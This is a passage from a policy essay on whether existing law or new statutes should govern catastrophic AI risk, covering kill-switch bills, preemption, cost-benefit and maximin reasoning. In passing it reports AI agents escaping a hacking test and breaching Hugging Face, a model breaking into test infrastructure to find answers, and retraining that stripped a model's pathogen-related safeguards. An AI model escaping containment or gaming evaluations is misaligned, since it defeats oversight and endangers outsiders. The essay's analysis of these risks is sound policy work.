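Unlike the state laws, two federal bills would add the power to stop a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would enforce the Department of Homeland Security's emergency shutdown orders with penalties of up to $20 million a day, but it would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

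The FRONTIER Act fits the control case better. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. In the earlier example, the maximum penalty of $10 million a day would be about three times the company's daily profit from its new model.

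But this would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary refused to use the new power, perhaps thinking the danger was a hoax, officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose instead.

As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. For the control case, replacing three state laws that cannot stop a test with a federal law that can might be worthwhile, but not if the federal government fails to enforce it.

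Companies have argued that they need one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told the panel described by Keith that inconsistent rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. That is a fair complaint about AI regulation in general, but it has less force here because the three state laws are similar and their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

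The choice may no longer be necessary, because in November Trahan proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes by the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a Trump veto.

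## Choosing between extended interpretation and new legislation

The Congress that meets in January 2027 could create some of the powers that general law lacks, or it could leave AI developers to the courts and existing agencies. In *Slippery slop*, Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, urges prosecutors to use existing laws against AI executives now, and she also thinks Congress will need to legislate. Most other writers emphasize one approach over the other.

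### Arguments for relying on general law

The simplest argument is that general law already applies. In *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, an essay for the Foundation for Economic Education, Chisholm cites a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada negligent in 2024 because its chatbot had invented a refund policy. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes Rohit Chopra, a former head of the American consumer finance regulator, as saying, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

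That is true, but most of the harms these writers list have an identifiable victim and a company that sold or used a product. The Cato Institute generally prefers existing law, but its November 2026 paper, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, concedes that tort law probably cannot address harm by agents that a company uses only internally, like those that attacked Hugging Face. This goes slightly too far, because somebody physically injured by an escaped agent could still sue for negligence.

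Defenders of general law also value how it develops. Chisholm thinks thousands of judges hearing real disputes will learn more than a central body that writes rules in advance. One judge's mistake affects a few people until a higher court corrects it, while a mistake in a national statute can last for decades. Dickinson counts over 150 federal AI bills in the 2023–2024 Congress and argues that legal restraint leaves both law and technology free to evolve.

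The R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* rejects this view of the courts, although R Street also opposes heavy regulation. Many claims never reach a judge, and the rest can take years. Settlements often keep confidential what the parties learned. By the time a precedent emerges, the technology has changed. R Street still prefers general law to new liability schemes, but it wants courts to enforce standards that others have developed rather than invent their own.

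Another argument is that legislators cannot foresee what AI will do. Like Dickinson, Chisholm thinks that panic over new inventions produces bad rules, and that the real dangers are often ones few people foresaw. Rules can also outlast their usefulness. American regulators still generally require drone operators to keep their aircraft in sight, which holds up uses such as delivering medicine. Prediction is hard, and Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, mention forecasts that underestimated the growth of solar power for over a decade.

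Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that officials should regulate AI as a technology, from design and training to release, as well as particular uses of it. A developer would have to show that a system was safe enough before going ahead, so legislators would not have to list every way it might fail. Uncertainty is a poor argument for waiting, because the benefits of AI are as hard to predict as its dangers and, as *Radical Optionality* points out, delay has its own risks.

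A September 2026 Washington Post editorial, summarised in The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?*, made a blunter case for liability. It argued that AI models are products built by corporations, and that the threat of "ruinous damages" should make those corporations careful now. The Post suspected that calls for all of humanity to respond were a way for AI companies to share the blame for any future catastrophe. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, likewise thinks tort law's existing category of ultrahazardous activity suits a risk that nobody can fully remove.

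The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein argued that punishing the people responsible won't help if AI gets out of control. Damages also stop working once they are large enough to ruin a company, as Weil and Ramakrishnan both accept. But the Post is right that a novel danger does not relieve a company of ordinary responsibility, and new legislation should not relieve it either.

### Arguments for new rules

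Arbel and colleagues argue that courts usually act after harm, if they act at all. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to a wrongdoer, judges have too many cases, and the penalties may be too small to deter anyone. Some serious errors also leave no victim who could sue. In one early training run at OpenAI, a programming mistake reversed the system's reward, so the model learned to write what human raters disliked most and produced a stream of obscene text. The staff were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Arbel and colleagues think such an event should count as a major accident, and they propose requiring firms to get a license before developing or deploying a new AI system.

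Defenders of general law can reply that people change their behaviour when they expect to be sued, and that courts can grant injunctions before harm occurs. But *Hunt v. OpenAI* shows how difficult it is for a private citizen to get an injunction. Chisholm's objection to licensing is more serious. A regulator who approves a drug that kills someone faces hearings and headlines, but nobody notices the patients who die while a useful drug waits for approval, so officials have a reason to refuse too often. This objection is strong against licensing every chatbot but weak against inspecting a hacking test that AI agents have already escaped from, because the test can wait a few weeks.

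New rules could also bring out facts that only the companies know. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren’t Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its Mythos model could discover unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic alone decided to withhold the model from the public and chose the partners that would help fix the flaws. According to the essay, no independent body had evaluated the model and no regulator had advance notice. Even a company may not know the facts at first. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A claimant can demand a company's documents once she has sued, but she has to know that something happened before she can sue.

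Regulators would depend on the companies they regulate for information and expertise, which would give those companies influence over the rules. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that the companies whose engineering caused the Hugging Face breach largely wrote the regulatory response to it. It also says the main proposals, such as audits and embedded evaluators, leave out the design of test environments and would burden smaller competitors. The claim about test environments is too strong, since an auditor could inspect them if the law required it. Industry influence is a real danger, but it seems a better reason to give inspectors independent pay and access than to have no inspectors. Courts applying existing law also have to hear from the companies' experts.

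Finally, elected officials should decide how much danger everyone accepts in return for new medicines and faster growth, because voters can remove them. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare stretched statutes to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, since both solve an immediate problem but make later work harder. Their example is the June export order against Anthropic, which ended after informal negotiations. They want Congress to set up an expert agency instead of adding more workarounds.

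But Congress may not act. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, that Democrats will have 56, and that the bill could still face a veto. Cato fears that Congress might give a president a shutdown power broad enough to censor models.

People who want legislation also disagree about who should pass it. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress must do it, not the states, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. In September, 23 states asked Congress to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that unless Congress acts, states have an opportunity and perhaps a moral duty to protect their citizens.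 The country's governors want to divide the work, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, with the federal government overseeing national and international risks and states governing uses of AI in areas they already supervise. This division fits the three test cases fairly well, because an escaped agent or a virus crosses state lines at once, while states already supervise many of the utilities and hospitals that may come to depend on AI.

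### What legal reasoning cannot supply

Legislators who accept that some new rules are necessary must still decide how strict to make them. Legal reasoning is less useful for that decision because it provides no probability of extinction, no value for future lives and no precedent for an irreversible loss.

A court can decide whether a driver was probably speeding from witness testimony and skid marks, but there are no past cases of human extinction from which to estimate a frequency, and published guesses at its probability differ enormously. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers who have long criticised environmental alarm distrust the assumptions and mathematics behind such figures. They accept that AI agents bring real risks, but want people to examine how a catastrophe could happen instead of arguing over one number.

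Precedent fails for a different reason. A judge can compare an AI laboratory with a reactor or an explosives factory, but in every decided case people survived to learn from the mistake, and no one would survive to learn from one that caused human extinction.

### A calculation that justifies almost any rule

Economists can put a price on a catastrophe with a method that is useful for ordinary risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use roughly this method to value a life at $10 million, and the figure of $80 quadrillion for extinction is based on that value.

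A rule that costs $5 billion a year breaks even if it reduces the annual chance of extinction by its cost divided by the size of the loss:

$5 billion ÷ $80 quadrillion = 0.0000000625, or 1 in 16 million

If each life saved is valued at $10 million, a rule costing $500 billion a year would pass a cost-benefit test by cutting the risk of extinction by only 1 in 160,000. Hardly anyone who thinks AI could cause extinction would insist that a serious safety rule reduces the risk by less than that. But even a rule that consumed everything the world produces in a year, roughly $120 trillion, would pass if it cut the risk by about 1 in 670. That result is absurd, because people could not live on what was left. The $10 million figure comes from small payments that people can afford to make to reduce their own risk of death, and nobody could pay at the same rate to save the whole species.

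The calculation also doesn't help in choosing between rules. Suppose annual audits cost $5 billion a year and licensing costs $50 billion, and each might reduce the risk by anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. After costs, the audits would be worth between $75 billion and nearly $8 trillion a year, and licensing between $30 billion and nearly $8 trillion. Both pass easily, but which is better depends on how much each would reduce the risk, which nobody knows. If licensing moved training to a more reckless developer and raised the risk by 1 in a million, it would cause $80 billion in expected harm a year.

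Opponents of regulation can use the same arithmetic. If AI would reduce the annual chance of extinction from pandemics by 1 in 16 million, delaying AI for a year would cost $5 billion.

The count so far includes only people alive now. Adding future generations requires deciding how much to discount, which means giving less weight to harms and benefits the later they arrive. Economists discount money partly because a dollar invested today will be worth more later, but they disagree about whether a life is worth less because it comes later. The choice matters little for an extinction next year, because the loss of the eight billion people alive now would already be enormous.

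The discount rate matters much more for slow dangers. Suppose growing dependence on AI might lead to extinction in 200 years, at a loss of $80 quadrillion. American agencies have used discount rates from 2% to 7%. At 2%, that loss counts as about $1.5 quadrillion today, so spending $5 billion would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of the loss by about 1 in 300,000. At 7%, the loss counts as only $106 billion, and the same spending would have to cut the chance by about 1 in 21. A judge could not find the right rate in earlier decisions, because the choice depends on what living people owe future generations.

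### Posner's numbers and Sunstein's worst case

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended this kind of calculation in his book *Catastrophe* (2004), but used it more carefully. He put the cost of extinction at a deliberately low $600 trillion. If a particle collider had a 1-in-10-million chance each year of destroying humanity, the expected cost would be $60 million a year, which one could compare with the value of the experiments. On Posner's figure, the $5 billion rule would have to cut the annual risk by 1 in 120,000 to justify its cost.

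Posner also suggested running the calculation backwards. Suppose a government spends $1 billion a year on a programme that would completely remove a risk of extinction. Dividing that by $600 trillion gives an annual risk of 1 in 600,000. If officials think the risk is higher, they should be willing to spend more. This can show whether officials' spending is consistent with their beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are right. He also suggested looking for a range between clearly too little spending and clearly too much, rather than the ideal amount.

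The main objection is that all these methods still need a dollar figure for the loss and a rough estimate of how much a precaution reduces the risk. Posner's figure for the loss is less than a hundredth of the $80 quadrillion above, and neither is obviously wrong. He did not expect courts to make these estimates. He thought lawyers generally understood too little science, and he proposed an expert board that could forbid research posing an undue risk to human survival.

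In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed replacing the precautionary principle with a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for cases where officials cannot assign probabilities at all. Officials might then follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Arbel and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI.

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein argued that the maximin rule, which favors the option with the least bad worst case, is generally a bad way to regulate, because people who attend only to the worst case will give up large benefits to avoid remote dangers. He thought the rule makes more sense when probabilities are unknown, the worst case is catastrophic and precautions don't sacrifice enormous gains. The third condition is a problem for applying the rule to AI, because AI's supporters expect enormous gains from it.

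Arbel and colleagues reply that regulation need not mean a ban, that human life is already valuable without miracles from AI, and that officials could relax the rules if an emergency such as an asteroid or a deadly pandemic made advanced AI urgent. They acknowledge that slower development might leave the technology unready in that emergency, but do not think this justifies having no regulation. Their best argument is that extinction is irreversible, while later generations can still speed up development. But delay can also do permanent harm, for example to people who die before a cure arrives.

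A deeper problem with using maximin to choose between laws is that no law can reduce the chance of extinction to zero. Even under a worldwide ban, somebody might secretly build the dangerous system. The worst outcome is therefore the same under audits, licensing, a ban or no law at all, so maximin, applied strictly, ranks them equally. To prefer one of these options, maximin's supporters have to argue that it makes extinction less likely, which relies on the probabilities they were trying to avoid.

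Neither method can settle the choice alone, but both help. Posner's approach works best on a particular hazard, where people can compare precautions by their cost and physical effects. Sunstein's gives a reason to put the burden of proof on a developer that wants to run a dangerous test, since a mistaken delay usually does far less harm than a mistaken approval. This is close to the advice of the Breakthrough writers, and even to Chisholm's test for a new rule. He asks lawmakers to name the danger, show why current law falls short and fit the remedy to it.

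### Four questions to ask in order

An official or legislator who faces a particular danger can apply Chisholm's test without agreeing on the probability of extinction. She can ask:

1. Is somebody committing a wrongful act, or about to commit one?
2. Can anyone sue or regulate in time?
3. Is there a remedy that works before the loss?
4. Is there enough legal authority for reading the existing rule this way?

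If every answer is yes, she should use existing law now. If any answer is no, she can tell from it what a new statute has to supply. The question of authority comes last only because there is little point in arguing over a reading that would not help even if a court accepted it. A "no" on authority still rules out the reading, however useful it would be.

If a state attorney general learns that a developer is about to repeat a hacking test from which its AI agents have escaped, all four answers are probably yes, and no new statute is necessary. If nobody outside the company knows about the test, the second answer changes to no. The missing law is then a duty to report, and a new kind of damages claim would not help.

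| | Control case | Weapon case | Dependence case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful act? | Probably, if the company knew its containment was weak | Yes by the attacker; harder to prove against the developer | Usually none |
| Someone who can act in time? | A state attorney general, if warned | The EU for models on its market; in the United States, mostly regulators of laboratories | Regulators of power, banking and medicine, each in its own industry |
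| Remedy before the loss? | Disconnecting the test, while the company still controls the agent | Safeguards, DNA screening and withdrawal from sale; no recall of published parameters | Minimum staffing and regular practice without AI |
| Authority for the reading? | Probably in state nuisance law; no clear federal power to halt training | Clear in the EU; reasonable for DNA screening in the United States, weak for controlling a model's answers | Often good within one industry; none for the whole economy |
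| What a legislature should add | Advance reporting, inspection and a power to stop internal tests | A minimum safety standard before release, including open release | A public body that measures dependence across industries |

In the dependence case, the answer to the first question is no, so a court has nothing to rule on. The other three questions are still worth asking because regulators can sometimes make rules before anyone does wrong.

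The answers to these questions are often matters of degree, and a developer's lawyers will dispute each of them. Elected legislators must still decide how much safety is worth when a precaution is very expensive. The questions are most useful for separating dangers that officials can address now under existing law from those that need new legislation.

### Middle courses

A legislature can pass a clarifying amendment, a short change that removes doubt about how an existing rule applies to AI, instead of leaving old law alone or writing a complete AI code. Cato suggests settling how tort law applies to agents still in development, so that companies pay for harm that currently costs them nothing. A legislature could provide, for example, that a company is liable for its internal agents as it is for its employees. Courts would keep the rest of tort law and could go on adapting it.

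Such an amendment could also divide responsibility along the supply chain. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes a proposal by Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis. He would trace an injury through five sets of human choices: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and monitoring afterwards. Hilbert thinks existing legal principles can organise these choices, although many of the rules were not designed for AI.

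Clarifying amendments could hurt people who are already suing, because a defendant may argue that the legislature would not have changed a rule that already covered AI. The legislature should therefore state in the amendment that it takes no position on the earlier law. Such an amendment would also mostly affect what happens after harm occurs, so it would do little for the weapon case.

Cato also suggests regulatory sandboxes, in which officials suspend some requirements for a limited time while a company tries a product under other conditions. A sandbox could help a hospital test diagnostic software, but it is a poor fit for a hacking test, where a failure would hurt people who never agreed to take part.

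A second possibility is to base developers' duties on what their models can do. Developers would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and their further duties would depend on the results. For example, if tests showed that a model could substantially help beginners make a pathogen, its developer might have to protect it strongly against theft and might not be allowed to publish its parameters.

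The tests would have to include the model without its safeguards. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which a Meta model refused to help someone obtain the 1918 influenza virus. Researchers then spent about $200 on further training to remove the safeguards, and the retrained model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that instructions are not the hardest part of making such a weapon, but the developer's safeguards offered little protection once anyone could retrain the model.

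Models can recognise when they are being tested and sometimes attack the test. Porcaro mentions a government evaluation in which a model tried to break into the testing infrastructure of the UK's AI Security Institute to find answers to an impossible task. The law would therefore need to protect the tests, and to treat untested models as dangerous so that developers gain nothing by not testing.

Cato wants the threshold for government action to be as clear-cut as possible. It likes the definition in a draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers, which uses the same casualty and dollar figures as California's SB 53. But nobody can observe before a release whether a model will contribute to 50 deaths, so officials would have to predict it, and the precise number would make their guess look more exact than it is. A specified test result would be easier for both sides to check.

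Cato would also require a judge's approval before any shutdown, which is a good protection against a vindictive president. Approval need not be slow, since American judges can already approve search warrants by telephone, but it could still take too long if an agent were copying itself to other computers. Officials might have the power to order a 48-hour pause, which would end unless a judge extended it.

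Expiry dates are a third possibility. They make a statute written in alarm less likely to outlast its reasons, because legislators must vote again to keep it. The same requirement can also end a rule that is still needed. The federal ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, because Congress did not renew it. A deadlocked Congress could likewise let an AI safety law lapse as the danger was growing.

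A safer law would let only the details expire, such as computation thresholds and test methods, and keep the basic duty to assess and control catastrophic risks. Legislators could also put a short time limit on any federal rule that blocks state laws. Keith reports that the proposed Frontier AI Act contains a three-year preemption provision. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A one-year limit would meet part of his objection, because states could act again sooner if Congress had not kept its own rules up to date.
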